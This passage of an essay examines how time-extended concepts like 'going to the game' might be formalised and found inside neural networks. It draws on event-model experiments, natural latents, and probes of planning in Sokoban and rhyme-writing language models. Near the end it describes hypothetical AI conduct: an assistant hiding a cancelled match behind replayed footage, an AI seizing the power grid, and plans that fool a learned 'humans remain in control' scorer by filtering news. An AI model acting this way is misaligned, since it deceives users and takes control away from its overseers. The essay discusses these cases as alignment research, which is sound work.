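Here C_k is the number of earlier scenes of type k. The stickiness λ is there because events last a while, and a small α makes new types unlikely. Suppose an observer has seen 60 scenes of football games, 30 of food deliveries and 60 of days at home, with λ = 50 and α = 10. If the last scene was from a football game, the weights are 110 for football, 30 for deliveries, 60 for days at home and 10 for a new type. The next scene therefore has a 52 per cent chance of being football and a 5 per cent chance of starting a new type. Statisticians call this rule a sticky Chinese restaurant process, after an imaginary restaurant where newcomers prefer tables that already have many people.

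Bayes' rule then multiplies each weight by how well that type predicted the scene. The model assigns the scene to the type with the highest product and doesn't revise earlier assignments.

Franklin and colleagues tested whether the model can apply a type to new people. They trained it on three exchanges in which one person asks another a question and gets an answer. They then showed it the same exchange between two people it had never encountered. It gave an 82 per cent probability that question and answer belonged to one event of the type it had learned. A script would need a programmer to leave blanks for the names, but this model had learned the pattern from three examples. (Franklin and colleagues did build the vectors for names and roles by hand in this test.)

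### A match score for a Saturday

The same machinery gives a match score for a stretch of Saturday. To keep the arithmetic short, let each scene have two numbers between 0 and 1: how dense the crowd around the woman is, and how full her hands are. Suppose the observer has learned three functions:

| Event type | Predicted next crowd | Predicted next load | Earlier scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football game | Halfway from the present value to 1 | 0 | 60 |
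| Food delivery | Halfway from the present value to 1 | 1 | 30 |
| Day at home | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Let E_k be the sum of the squared prediction errors over the stretch under type k, and set 2σ² to 0.25. If we treat the stretch as one event of a known type, the probability that it is a football game is

score = 60·e^(−4E_football) / (60·e^(−4E_football) + 30·e^(−4E_delivery) + 60·e^(−4E_home)).

A fan goes from the platform, where the crowd is 0.2, to the train, where it is 0.6. "Football game" predicted exactly 0.6, so E_football is 0. The other errors are 1 for the delivery and 0.36 for the day at home, which gives a score of 60/(60 + 0.5 + 14.2), or 0.80. Other stretches work the same way:

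| Stretch | Crowd | Load | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended, as far as the train | 0.2, 0.6 | 0, 0 | 0.80 |
| Attended, as far as the stands | 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.99 |
| Called off, back home | 0.2, 0.6, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Delivers food, carrying crates throughout | 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.00 |
| Delivers food, puts a crate down to watch a corner | 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.66 |
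| Stayed home | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.12 |
| Left at half-time | 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.74 |
| Headset, filmed from across the room | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.12 |
| Headset, as she sees it | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |

This meets several of Byrnes's requests. The score comes in degrees, depends on what happens along the way, and uses functions that a network could learn without being given a definition. The score is already high during the train ride, so the model can recognise an outing before it is complete.

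But the score measures how confident the observer is about the type of event, not how fully the afternoon fits that type. The 0.74 for leaving at half-time would rise if the observer had seen fewer days at home, even though she would have attended the same amount of the game. The problem is clearer with the woman who puts down a crate. "Football game" and "food delivery" predict her scenes equally well, and her score for "football game" is two-thirds only because the observer has seen twice as many football scenes as deliveries. The full model could put a boundary before the corner kick, so that she delivers food and then goes to the football, but that would also be wrong.

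### How well the models agree with people

Franklin and colleagues ran their model on three of the films from the 2006 study. Another network first compressed each frame from more than 230,000 numbers to 100. The model had no information about what a person or a sink was. It marked a boundary at the sink in 44 per cent of runs and at the dishwasher in 48 per cent, close to or above the share of viewers who did. It never marked one when the tap went on, perhaps because that changes the picture very little and recognising its importance requires knowing what taps are for. The model's average correlation with the group was 0.168, compared with 0.29 for human viewers. Shuffling its boundaries gave values mostly between −0.067 and 0.080.

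The model therefore does better than chance but worse than a typical viewer, though it is within the range of individual people. The test was also narrow, using three short films of simple tasks. A stadium has many people working together and plenty going on in the background, such as birds and cars, and Franklin and colleagues expect either to make the task much harder for a model that doesn't represent objects.

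Nguyen and colleagues tried the model on a much larger collection of recordings, in which five actors made breakfast, groomed themselves and did other everyday activities. Each recording contained six or seven actions, such as making a bagel. The original model assigned nearly all of the 22 hours to only a few event types, partly because its clustering prior makes common types increasingly common. Nguyen and colleagues therefore gave all the old types equal weight, apart from the stickiness, and started each new type from a network that had learned what activities have in common.

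Nguyen and colleagues trained the new version in a single pass through 18 hours of recordings and tested it on more than three and a half hours of other recordings. It predicted a third of a second ahead from 30 numbers that summarised the actor's movements and the objects nearby. Online participants marked either the largest or the smallest meaningful units in each activity, giving 30 sets of marks per activity for each unit size. The researchers compared the models with the marks for small units, and adjusted the correlation for the number of boundaries because that number limits how high the correlation can be.

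| Version | When it reconsiders the event type | Agreement (0 = chance, 1 = typical person) |
|---|---|---|
| SEM-2.0 | At every step | 0.44 |
| Uncertainty-SEM | When its predictions become uncertain | 0.46 |
| PE-SEM | When its predictions turn out wrong | 0.32 |

Without being given the labels or the boundaries, all three versions also sorted the actions into types that matched human labels better than chance. They often used the same type when different actors did the same thing in different rooms. But Nguyen and colleagues say the models "still did not correspond well to human segmentation".

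The events these models found lasted less than half a minute on average, and the labelled actions lasted about 80 seconds, whereas an outing to a match can take five hours. Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no hierarchy, so it can't treat the journey, the match and the pie as parts of one larger event. It also can't combine types of event. Somebody who knows what lunches and meetings are can work out what a lunch meeting is, but the model would have to learn it from scratch. Franklin and colleagues suggest ways to add both abilities. *A Review of Mechanistic Models of Event Comprehension* (Nguyen, 2024) covers four other models, one of which learns the end states of events. The review also discusses how a hierarchy might work.

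A separate network for each event type may not be the right design. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the collection with one network that had three times as many hidden units, and it predicted better than SEM-2.0. But a single network doesn't label events, so it gives no match score unless someone finds the concept inside it.

### Inferring a goal from movement

The toy model could tell the spectator from the delivery woman only while she was holding a crate. People can also use the route somebody takes. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, suggest that observers assume other people act fairly efficiently and work backwards:

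P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

The first term on the right comes from a model of planning, in which an agent usually takes the action that brings it closer to its goal at the lowest cost but sometimes takes a worse one.

Suppose 99 per cent of the people inside the stadium are spectators and the rest are going to the kitchen. At each entrance to the stands, a spectator has a 10 per cent chance of walking past, and somebody going to the kitchen has a 90 per cent chance. After the woman passes one entrance, the probability that she is going to the kitchen is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099), or 8 per cent. After she passes three, it is 88 per cent, even if the observer hasn't seen a crate.

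Baker and colleagues tested the idea on 16 people, who watched dots move through simple mazes towards one of three marked goals. The films stopped partway, and people rated how likely each goal was. In one maze, where the dot went around a wall, people rated one of the goals beyond it much less likely if the wall had a gap, since a dot heading there would have gone through. In this experiment, the best model allowed the goal to change. It could explain why the fan rides towards the stadium and then turns back, which a model with one fixed goal would have to treat as a mistake.

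Baker and colleagues assume a particular kind of near-rational planner and a short list of possible goals, which lets them avoid the problem shown by Armstrong and Mindermann's result. These assumptions are reasonable when the agents are dots moving in a maze.

The goals are also limited. In the basic model, a goal is a state of the environment, such as being at point A. Baker and colleagues call this "clearly too inflexible" for the goals people attribute to each other. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended the approach to social goals like helping somebody up a hill. Adding "going to the football game" would require a planner that represents which actions serve that goal, and so already contains the concept. Everyday activities also have a huge number of possible states. *Computational State Space Models for Activity and Intention Recognition. A Feasibility Study*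 reports that a first attempt at this kind of inference, with plans averaging 91.6 actions, led to several hundred million states and did worse than a much simpler statistical model.

### Events as shapes in a space

In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors gives a more general theory of graded concepts. He describes things as points in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, size or weight. A natural concept is a *convex* region, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. The best example lies near the centre of the region, which fits Rosch's findings.

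Massimo Warglien, Gärdenfors and Matthijs Westera extended this to events in 2012. In their account, an event contains at least a force vector and a result vector. When somebody pushes a cart, the force vector represents the push and the result vector represents the cart's change of position. Two pushes are more similar the closer their vectors are, so the account needs no separate rule for degrees of similarity.

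Convexity makes sense for the length of an outing. If watching 60 minutes and watching 90 both count as going to the game, watching 75 should too. It is harder to apply to the rest of the concept. The fan can go by train or bus, and it isn't clear what lies between them. Watching a match also has no obvious result vector, because the main change is in what she knows and feels. The theory doesn't specify which dimensions an afternoon at the football would need. In Structured Event Memory, a network learns part of such a space, at least for films of people washing dishes.

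### Plans, intentions and value

Structured Event Memory, which appeared a year before Byrnes's post, is a formal method for measuring how well events match learned, time-extended concepts. His claim that nobody knows how to formalise this is therefore too strong if it covers an observer recognising that somebody is washing the dishes. But his concept also has to apply to plans that an agent is still considering.

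A model that predicts the next scene can also generate a series of scenes by using each prediction as the input for the next. *Episodic representation* argues that people's mental models of events can represent different ways an event might unfold. Franklin and colleagues mention a 2019 system in which an artificial agent learned more efficiently when its predictions depended on the type of event. But Nguyen and colleagues' models predict only a third of a second ahead, so a five-hour outing would take 54,000 steps, and errors would build up. The fan's breakfast plan is also just a few words long, and something would have to turn those words into scenes.

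Suppose that works, and the plan gets the average score of the Saturdays it might lead to. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the league calls off the match, the toy scores give 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.25, or about 0.92. If the chance is 50 per cent, they give 0.62. But her plan is equally a plan to go to the game in both cases, and only its chance of success has changed. A match score for plans would have to separate how well a plan fits the concept from how likely it is to succeed.

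Intention is missing in a different way. *The role of event understanding in guiding attentional selection in real-world scenes* lists people's goals among the things viewers track, along with time, place and causes. One could add a goal to each scene vector and use inverse planning to guess it. That would help an observer in the stadium, but the fan doesn't learn where she is going by watching which entrances she passes. Unlike the logics of intention, neither model includes a commitment that would keep her on the train.

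These models also don't represent what anyone wants. A fan who has often missed the last train home will recognise that event immediately, and it will fit her learned type very well, even though she doesn't want it to happen. A designer could give the football game a positive weight and the missed train a negative one, but predictable games would still get high scores. If the home side scores twice in stoppage time, the prediction errors rise and the game gets a lower score for fit, even though it is the kind of game she hopes for.

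## What a learned concept is, and whether neural networks learn plans

Structured Event Memory learns event types that predict the next scene, and it works whether or not those types stand for anything outside the model. An AI that is supposed to get the fan to a football match must also identify which things in the world she means by "the game", or find a variable in its own model that plays the same role as the concept does in hers.

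### The pointers problem

John Wentworth described the difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He models a person as an agent that maximises expected utility and has a causal model of the world. Most variables in the model are *latent*, meaning that the person infers them rather than observing them. The fan infers a train, a crowd and a match from the light that reaches her eyes. Her utility depends mostly on the true values of latent variables like these. She wants to be at a match, not just to believe that she is at one.

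Suppose an AI assistant tried to maximise a user's estimate of how well things were going. If the league called off a match, the assistant could hide the news and play last season's match in her headset. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person can't penalise a massacre that the pictures don't show, so the AI may conclude that people prefer massacres to stay out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead works only if they can foresee the consequences, and a premodern person couldn't even have understood a proposal about genetic engineering.

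So the AI should care about the true values of the variables. But the variables are part of the person's model, and some may not correspond to anything outside it. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy, which raises the question of what the AI should do if there are no ghosts.

The *pointers problem* is to work out which functions of which variables in the environment, or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. An AI that adopts the fan's model inherits her mistakes, but if it keeps its own model, "the game" may be undefined in it. The AI can't solve the problem by watching her choices either, because they depend only on her estimates and reveal nothing about how much she values things she can't affect, such as the happiness of strangers. De Blanc's ontological crises raise a similar question about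 an AI that replaces its own model.

Wentworth thinks that at least some concepts, such as "tree", correspond to something in the world. You can learn a good deal about other trees by looking at one, and an alien with a very different model could discover the same pattern. A theory of concepts should explain how "tree" differs from "ghost" in this respect.

### Two conditions for a natural latent

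Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, offer part of such a theory. They imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable, but the two latents may be different. Alice wants a guarantee that anybody who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers, whatever latent Bob had chosen. Her latent Λ has to meet two conditions:

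- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂.

A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas in a box is one, at least approximately. You can measure it in any small region of the box, and once you know it, learning the exact state of one region doesn't help you predict the exact state of a distant region.

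The proof relies on Bob's latent meeting the mediation condition too. Bob's latent must then contain any information that X₁ and X₂ share, since otherwise X₁ and X₂ would still be related after we fixed the latent's value. Alice's latent can be worked out from either observable, so it is shared information, and Bob's latent must determine it.

The guarantee also requires redundancy, which means that X₁ and X₂ must each determine Alice's latent on their own. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once he knows X₁ there is no remaining connection between X₁ and X₂ to explain. He could equally use X₂. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must be a function of whichever one he chooses.

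Real cases meet the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits of entropy, where 1 bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss and 0 is certainty. If Bob's latent violates mediation by at most ε_m bits, and each observable alone leaves at most ε_r bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most

ε_m + 2ε_r

bits of uncertainty about hers. In their worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The two batches nearly always agree, and each leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result for the first batch. Somebody who knows the coin's bias can therefore work out that result to within about 0.12 bits.

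### Is there a match on today?

The concept "a football match is on today" does well by this standard. Suppose there is a match every second Saturday. On match days, the streets around the stadium are crowded, traffic is heavy, and the local radio station broadcasts a commentary, each with probability 0.99. On other Saturdays, each has probability 0.01. Once we know whether there is a match, the three are independent.

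Crowds and heavy traffic each occur on half of all Saturdays. If they were unrelated, they would coincide on 25 per cent of Saturdays, but they coincide on 49 per cent. The match explains the whole difference, as mediation requires.

Redundancy holds approximately. Before any observation, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether there is a match. Someone who sees only the streets or only the traffic is 99 per cent sure one way or the other, which leaves 0.08 bits. By the theorem, any latent that fully explains the link between crowds and traffic leaves at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the match, roughly the same as being between 97 and 98 per cent sure. This applies even to a visitor who has never heard of football and whose model contains only "the days when everybody sings".

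An earlier post on the mathematics, also called *Natural Latents*, uses a weaker form of redundancy, in which the latent must be recoverable when any one part is missing. If we ignore the crowds, the traffic and the radio together leave only 0.02 bits of uncertainty about the latent. The weaker form matters for statistical patterns. A commenter asked about the claim that women are nicer than men on average, which nobody could infer from meeting one woman and one man. The reply was that removing one person from a large sample barely changes the average. The stronger form, in which each part alone is enough to recover the latent, gives much tighter error bounds.

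Whether the match is a natural latent depends on what else happens in town. If the stadium also holds concerts, we can infer only that there is a big event from the crowds and traffic, so the natural latent over those two observables is "big event". A rail strike causes a different problem because it makes more fans drive, which shrinks the crowd at the station and worsens the traffic whether or not there is a match. The latent would have to include the strike to make crowd and traffic independent, but we can't infer the strike from the radio commentary.

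### Does one woman's outing qualify?

The fan's plan does much worse. Suppose she plans to go to the game on one Saturday in five. She takes the 1:05 train on 90 per cent of those Saturdays, and on 20 per cent of the others to go shopping. She wears her team scarf on 80 per cent of the Saturdays when she plans to go and, because it is warm, on 30 per cent of the rest. Suppose also that, given her plan, whether she takes the train is independent of whether she wears the scarf.

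We start with 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the plan. Seeing whether she takes the train leaves 0.47 bits, and seeing whether she wears the scarf leaves 0.60. The theorem's limit is 2 × 0.60 = 1.2 bits, which is more than the uncertainty we started with, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. A commenter's discussion of the gas suggests a quicker check. A natural latent makes some combinations of observations very rare. For example, if one region of a gas is at 10°C, another is almost never at 20°C. The fan's plan fails this check, because she wears her scarf without taking the train on 21 per cent of Saturdays, whereas crowds without heavy traffic occur on only 1 per cent.

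Mediation also fails for events later in the day. Even if we know that she planned to go, whether she is in her seat at half past three and whether she knows the score at six are still related, because both depend on whether the league called off the match. A latent that explained this would have to include the league's decision, which we can't infer from anything in her morning.

Larger parts make redundancy easier to achieve. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a biased die as two blocks of 500, since a single roll gives very little information about the bias and 500 rolls give a lot. For the fan, one block could be everything she does up to Friday night, including buying the ticket and texting her friends, and the other could be everything she does on Saturday morning. Either block might well be enough to show what she is planning.

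Another of their examples fits plans even better. In some systems that change step by step, one component almost certainly persists for a long time while everything else gets thoroughly scrambled. That component is then an approximate natural latent between the system's earlier and later states. A settled intention seems to persist in this way. By Saturday noon the fan has forgotten what was on television the night before, but she still intends to go to the game, and she keeps that intention until she hears at a quarter past one that the game is off. If Bratman is right that people generally don't reconsider their plans, plans are good candidates for natural latents, at least for an observer who can look inside the planner's head.

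That would be one woman's plan on one Saturday, but the concept "going to the game" covers everybody's outings. The concept resembles the bias of the die. Two batches of 500 outings give nearly the same estimates of how many people take the train, buy a pie or leave early, so this pattern could be a natural latent between the batches. That would help explain why two people who have never attended the same match can still talk about going to one. But someone has to decide which afternoons to put in the batches, because if both include the crate deliveries, the pattern will include them too.

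A commenter on the earlier post used doughnuts to illustrate a related problem. Three boxes have the same ratio of large to small doughnuts, but only two of them have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate. If each part is a whole doughnut, the shared flavour ratio creates an extra connection between two of the parts, so the common size ratio no longer explains all the connections. Another commenter suggested treating size and flavour as separate variables, but noted that a method that allowed any split would find a spurious "abstraction" even in a collection of car tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and philosophy papers.

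The same commenter expected that the world mostly determines what the parts are, since causes act locally in space and time. That is plausible for trees, but less so for an outing to a football match. The parts of the outing include a ticket bought on Tuesday, a train journey and a Sunday-morning conversation about the second goal, and they are close in space and time to things that have nothing to do with football.

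The theorems are sound, but they assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂ and make the same predictions about both. Natural latents don't always exist, and no theorem in the paper shows that a brain or a neural network will use them when they do. Wentworth and Lorell argue intuitively that a predictor with limited capacity should tend to store a natural latent, because it contains just what one part of the world reveals about another. They also mention evidence from practice, such as babies learning words from a handful of examples, which suggests that babies do most of the work of picking out possible meanings before they hear the word.

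### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's *condensation* (2025) is another theory of how to choose latent variables. According to *Condensation*, a review by Abram Demski, it has similar goals and methods to Wentworth's work. Demski contrasts it with Shannon's information theory, which concerns how to encode information when all of it must be encoded. His follow-up, *Condensation and Relevance*, uses a physical analogy in which compression mashes all the information together, while condensation sorts it into separate droplets, so that you can answer a typical question by looking at only a few.

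A small example shows why this might produce concepts. A neighbour wants to keep track of four independent facts about Saturday, each with a 50% chance of being true: whether the fan is going to the game, whether it will rain, whether the shop is open and whether the fan's sister is visiting. He needs 4 bits however he stores them. If he compresses them into a single code, he has to unpack all 4 bits to answer any question. If he keeps four separate notes, he reads 1 bit to answer "Will she be out at three?" and 2 bits to answer "Will she get wet at the stadium?" When those two questions are equally common, he reads 1.5 bits on average instead of 4.

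The note about the game also helps him answer whether she will know the score tonight and whether he can borrow her car. It is worth keeping because it helps answer so many questions, even if he can't infer its contents from the train alone or the scarf alone. Condensation therefore seems to fit outings better than natural latents do.

The drawback is that concepts then depend on which questions are being asked. A stationmaster who cares only about how many people will board the 1:05 can group shoppers and spectators together. The steward at the turnstile needs to tell them apart, but he may not care whether a spectator leaves at half-time. People ask broadly similar questions about football, which may be why they have broadly similar concepts of it. An AI used to answer very different questions might classify the same Saturdays differently and could still make excellent predictions.

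### A network that plans in Sokoban

Both theories describe what a good learner would do. To find out what trained networks contain, researchers have to look inside them. Games are a convenient place to start because researchers know exactly what happened in each one.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban. The player moves around an eight-by-eight grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network is *model-free*, which means its designers gave it no world model and no planning procedure. It learned by trial and error over 250 million steps. It processes the board three times before each move.

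Bush and colleagues guessed that if the network planned, it would represent two facts about each square:

- whether the player will step onto the square later, and from which direction when it next does so;
- whether a box will be pushed off the square later, and in which direction the next one will go.

Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The values depend on the rest of the game, so no one can read them off the current board.

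Bush and colleagues looked for these facts with *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that predict a label from some of the network's internal activity. For every square, the network stores 32 numbers in each of its three layers. The probe multiplies these by a learned list of weights w_k for each value k, adds up the results, and picks the value with the highest total. It has only 160 weights, too few to work out a Sokoban strategy by itself. The probes were trained on 3,000 games and tested on 1,000 others, and they did far better than probes given only the board.

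When the decoded values are drawn as arrows on the board, they mostly form connected paths from boxes to targets. The network gradually builds several paths at once, extending some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. Sometimes it drops a route that turns out to be blocked and builds a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate with each extra round of processing.

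The arrows might predict the network's behaviour without causing it, so Bush and colleagues tested whether editing them changed what the network did. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the network takes the short route. To change a square's value to k, they added the probe's weights w_k to the network's 32 numbers for that square. They marked the squares on the short route "never" and set arrows directing the player or the box along the long route. An edit succeeded only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random weights of similar size.

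| Layer edited | Player walks the long way | Same, random weights | Box goes the long way | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the network uses the information the probes read, though it is a bit less clear-cut than the averages suggest because the random weights gave very uneven results. In the walking test, their success rates had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points, so some random edits must have worked often, perhaps because any large disturbance on the short route can steer the player away from it. The box result in the third layer is the most convincing, since random edits almost never worked there.

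Further evidence comes from copies of the network that Bush and colleagues saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. Copies whose plans the probes could read more accurately also solved more extra puzzles when given the five steps of standing still.

With a decoded plan like this, we can compute a match score before the player moves. Suppose the long way covers ten squares and the probe finds arrows along eight of them. We could say that the plan fits "taking the long way round" to degree 0.8. The concept is time-extended, the plan is incomplete, and the network learned to represent the plan without anyone programming it to. But we still have to define the concept ourselves, here as a list of ten squares, and no such list exists for "going to the football game".

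Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network with a different design, and in a simplified version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Their method depends on guessing beforehand what the plan will consist of, which is fairly easy in Sokoban because everything happens on squares.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

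Language models produce text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model writing a rhyming couplet could make up the second line as it goes along and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

Researchers at Anthropic investigated this in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with a line that ended in a comparison to a "starving rabbit". The researchers had trained a second network to imitate the model's workings using units that are easier to interpret, called features. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". So the planned word had also affected the words leading up to it, including the comparison.

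They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the new line ended with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tool missed some of these features, or the model doesn't always plan.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, point out that outsiders can't reproduce a result about a private model, and that the method takes a lot of resources. They devised tests that need fewer and ran them on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). They distinguish *forward planning*, in which a model represents a later word at an earlier position, from *backward planning*, in which it uses that representation to choose the words in between.

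For the forward part, they collected 105 opening lines for each of ten rhymes. To move a model from "-ing" to "-ight", they averaged its internal activity at the end of 85 lines for each rhyme, took the difference between the averages, multiplied it by 1.5, and added the result at a single token in a new "-ing" line. Given an opening line ending in "a bird's wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without the edit and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" with it. The edited models generally produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the correct rhyme before the edit.

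For the backward part, Maar and colleagues took second lines that a model had written, removed the last word of each, and asked the model to complete the line without showing it the first line. If the words in the middle had led up to a particular rhyme, the model should tend to produce that rhyme again. All the models did so more often than chance. They also used questions with answers like "elephant", where a model needs some information about the next word to choose "an". They conclude that this kind of planning is universal, and present in models with as few as a billion parameters.

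### Information that a network holds but doesn't use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) give a more sceptical account. They studied couplets in three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, with up to 70 billion parameters. They distinguished whether a probe can find the coming rhyme at the line break from whether the model relies on that information.

In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyme word much better than probes at later positions in the new line did, although the word was still about eight tokens away. In ordinary text, the same kind of probe predicted words eight tokens ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies. The advantage of the line break grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In the smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, it was indistinguishable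 from zero.

Ma and Rui then used *activation patching*: they ran a model on two different opening lines and copied its internal activity at one position from one run into the other. If the activity at the line break contains the plan, copying it should make the model use the other line's rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, it did so in up to 63 per cent of attempts. Patching worked at the last word of the first line in that model's early layers, but around layer 30 the position where it worked shifted to the line break. Five of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one position to another, accounted for about 90 per cent of the effect in the strictest test.

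In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching at the line break had almost no effect in any layer, while patching at the last word of the first line worked throughout. The models contained the information a probe needs to predict the rhyme, but they didn't use it at the line break and continued to rely on the word they had to rhyme with. Every other model that Ma and Rui tested behaved the same way.

This matters for Maar and colleagues' claim that planning is universal. Ma and Rui note that in most of the open models in that study, the effect also stayed at the last word of the first line. An edit there may change the sound the model is rhyming with, and the second line would then end differently even if the model had chosen nothing in advance. The test with the removed words is better evidence of planning, because it shows that earlier words prepare for the rhyme. It doesn't show that the model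 has picked a particular word, since a model that represented only the sound "-ight" and steered towards any of light, night or bright would also pass.

Ma and Rui's numbers are rough. The 63 per cent comes from five pairs of opening lines with twenty attempts each, and the rate varied from 40 to 90 per cent between pairs. Nobody knows why one family of models should move the rhyme to the line break when a larger model from another family doesn't. The couplets are a very small test of planning, and a model that doesn't store a rhyme at the line break might still store a plan for an essay or a piece of software somewhere else.

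### From a decoded plan to a concept that applies to plans

The Sokoban results lend some support to Byrnes's idea of using labelled examples to find a concept inside a learned world model. A linear probe does something similar, and in Sokoban a probe with very few weights found facts about the future that the network had never been trained to output.

But the Sokoban labels were exact and didn't have to be supplied by people, because the record of a finished game shows where each box went. People would have to label the football game. A probe finds whatever best separates its examples, and being inside the stadium during the match nearly always goes with watching it. The probe could therefore detect only whether someone is in the stadium and still be right almost every time. More labels from ordinary Saturdays would hardly help. The researcher would need to deliberately collect unusual cases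 where the two differ, such as deliveries and headsets.

The probes in these experiments also read out which plan a network has, such as an arrow on a square or the sound at the end of a line. A concept like "going to the game" has to group together plans that have little in common, such as taking the train alone and getting a lift with three friends. It also has to apply to plans that the agent considers and rejects, to other people's plans, and to outings that stop halfway. A network could have a plan for a particular outing that a probe can read, yet lack this concept.

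A researcher could test a language model for the concept roughly as Bush and colleagues tested their network. The researcher would train a probe on reports of finished outings by many different people, then apply it, without retraining, to a message in which somebody makes plans for next Saturday, the story of the woman on the 1:05 train, and a story about a woman with crates who stops to watch a corner kick. If the probe's outputs were sensible, the researcher would edit the model's activity along the same direction and check whether its advice about the day changed to match. None of the experiments on boxes and rhymes tested that kind of transfer. Ma and Rui's results are a good reason to include the editing step, since a probe might classify every story correctly using information that the model never uses when it gives advice.

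## Choosing plans by how well they fit a learned concept

Suppose that experiment worked, and researchers could read from an AI's internal activity how well any plan fits "going to the game". The AI would still need a way to turn such scores into a choice. Byrnes sketched one in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, for an AI that makes paperclips while people stay in charge:

1. Think of some possible plans.
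2. Give each plan a score p for how well it fits "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips".
3. Give each plan a score c for how well it fits "the humans will remain in control".
4. Combine the two scores, and carry out the plan that does best.

Byrnes suggested a weighted average or something more complicated for the last step. Suppose the AI has thought of three plans. It can run one factory and ask people before each expansion, buy up the steel industry and lobby against any regulation, or seize the power grid and convert every steelworks.

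| Plan | p | c | Equal weights | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Product p × c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factory, with permission | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Buy the steel industry | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Seize the power grid | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.10 |

With equal weights, the AI runs the one factory. With weights of 0.7 for paperclips and 0.3 for control, it buys the steel industry, and it ranks seizing the grid above running one factory. Buying the steel industry starts to score higher than running one factory when the weight on paperclips passes 5/9, or about 0.56, and the sketch gives a designer no reason to keep the weight below that.

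An average lets extra paperclips make up for lost control. The product makes this harder, because a very low c pulls the whole score down, and the one factory gets the highest score. A designer could also reject every plan with c below 0.8. But the AI would then ignore differences in control among the remaining plans, and would accept a c of 0.80 instead of 0.95 to make a few more paperclips.

Byrnes admitted that an AI with both preferences will make fewer paperclips than one that cares only about paperclips. He saw this as unavoidable rather than a design flaw. He pointed out that people also care about more than future results, and they still invented rocket engines.

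### Plans that fool the scorer

So far c has been correct. In another plan, the AI leaves parliaments, courts and company boards in place but filters all the news and advice that reaches them. Somebody who understood this plan would give it a c of 0.1. A learned scorer might give it 0.95, because in every example it has seen, people with working parliaments and courts were in control. With p at 1.0, the plan gets 0.975 with equal weights, 0.985 with the unequal ones and 0.95 as a product. It wins under all three rules, so changing the rule won't help.

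The danger grows with the number of plans the AI considers. Suppose the scorer overrates one plan in 1,000 this badly. An AI that considers 10 plans has a 1 per cent chance of including such a plan. The chance is about 10 per cent with 100 plans, 63 per cent with 1,000, and over 99.99 per cent with 10,000. The AI picks such a plan whenever it considers one, because the plan's score is higher than that of any accurately scored plan.

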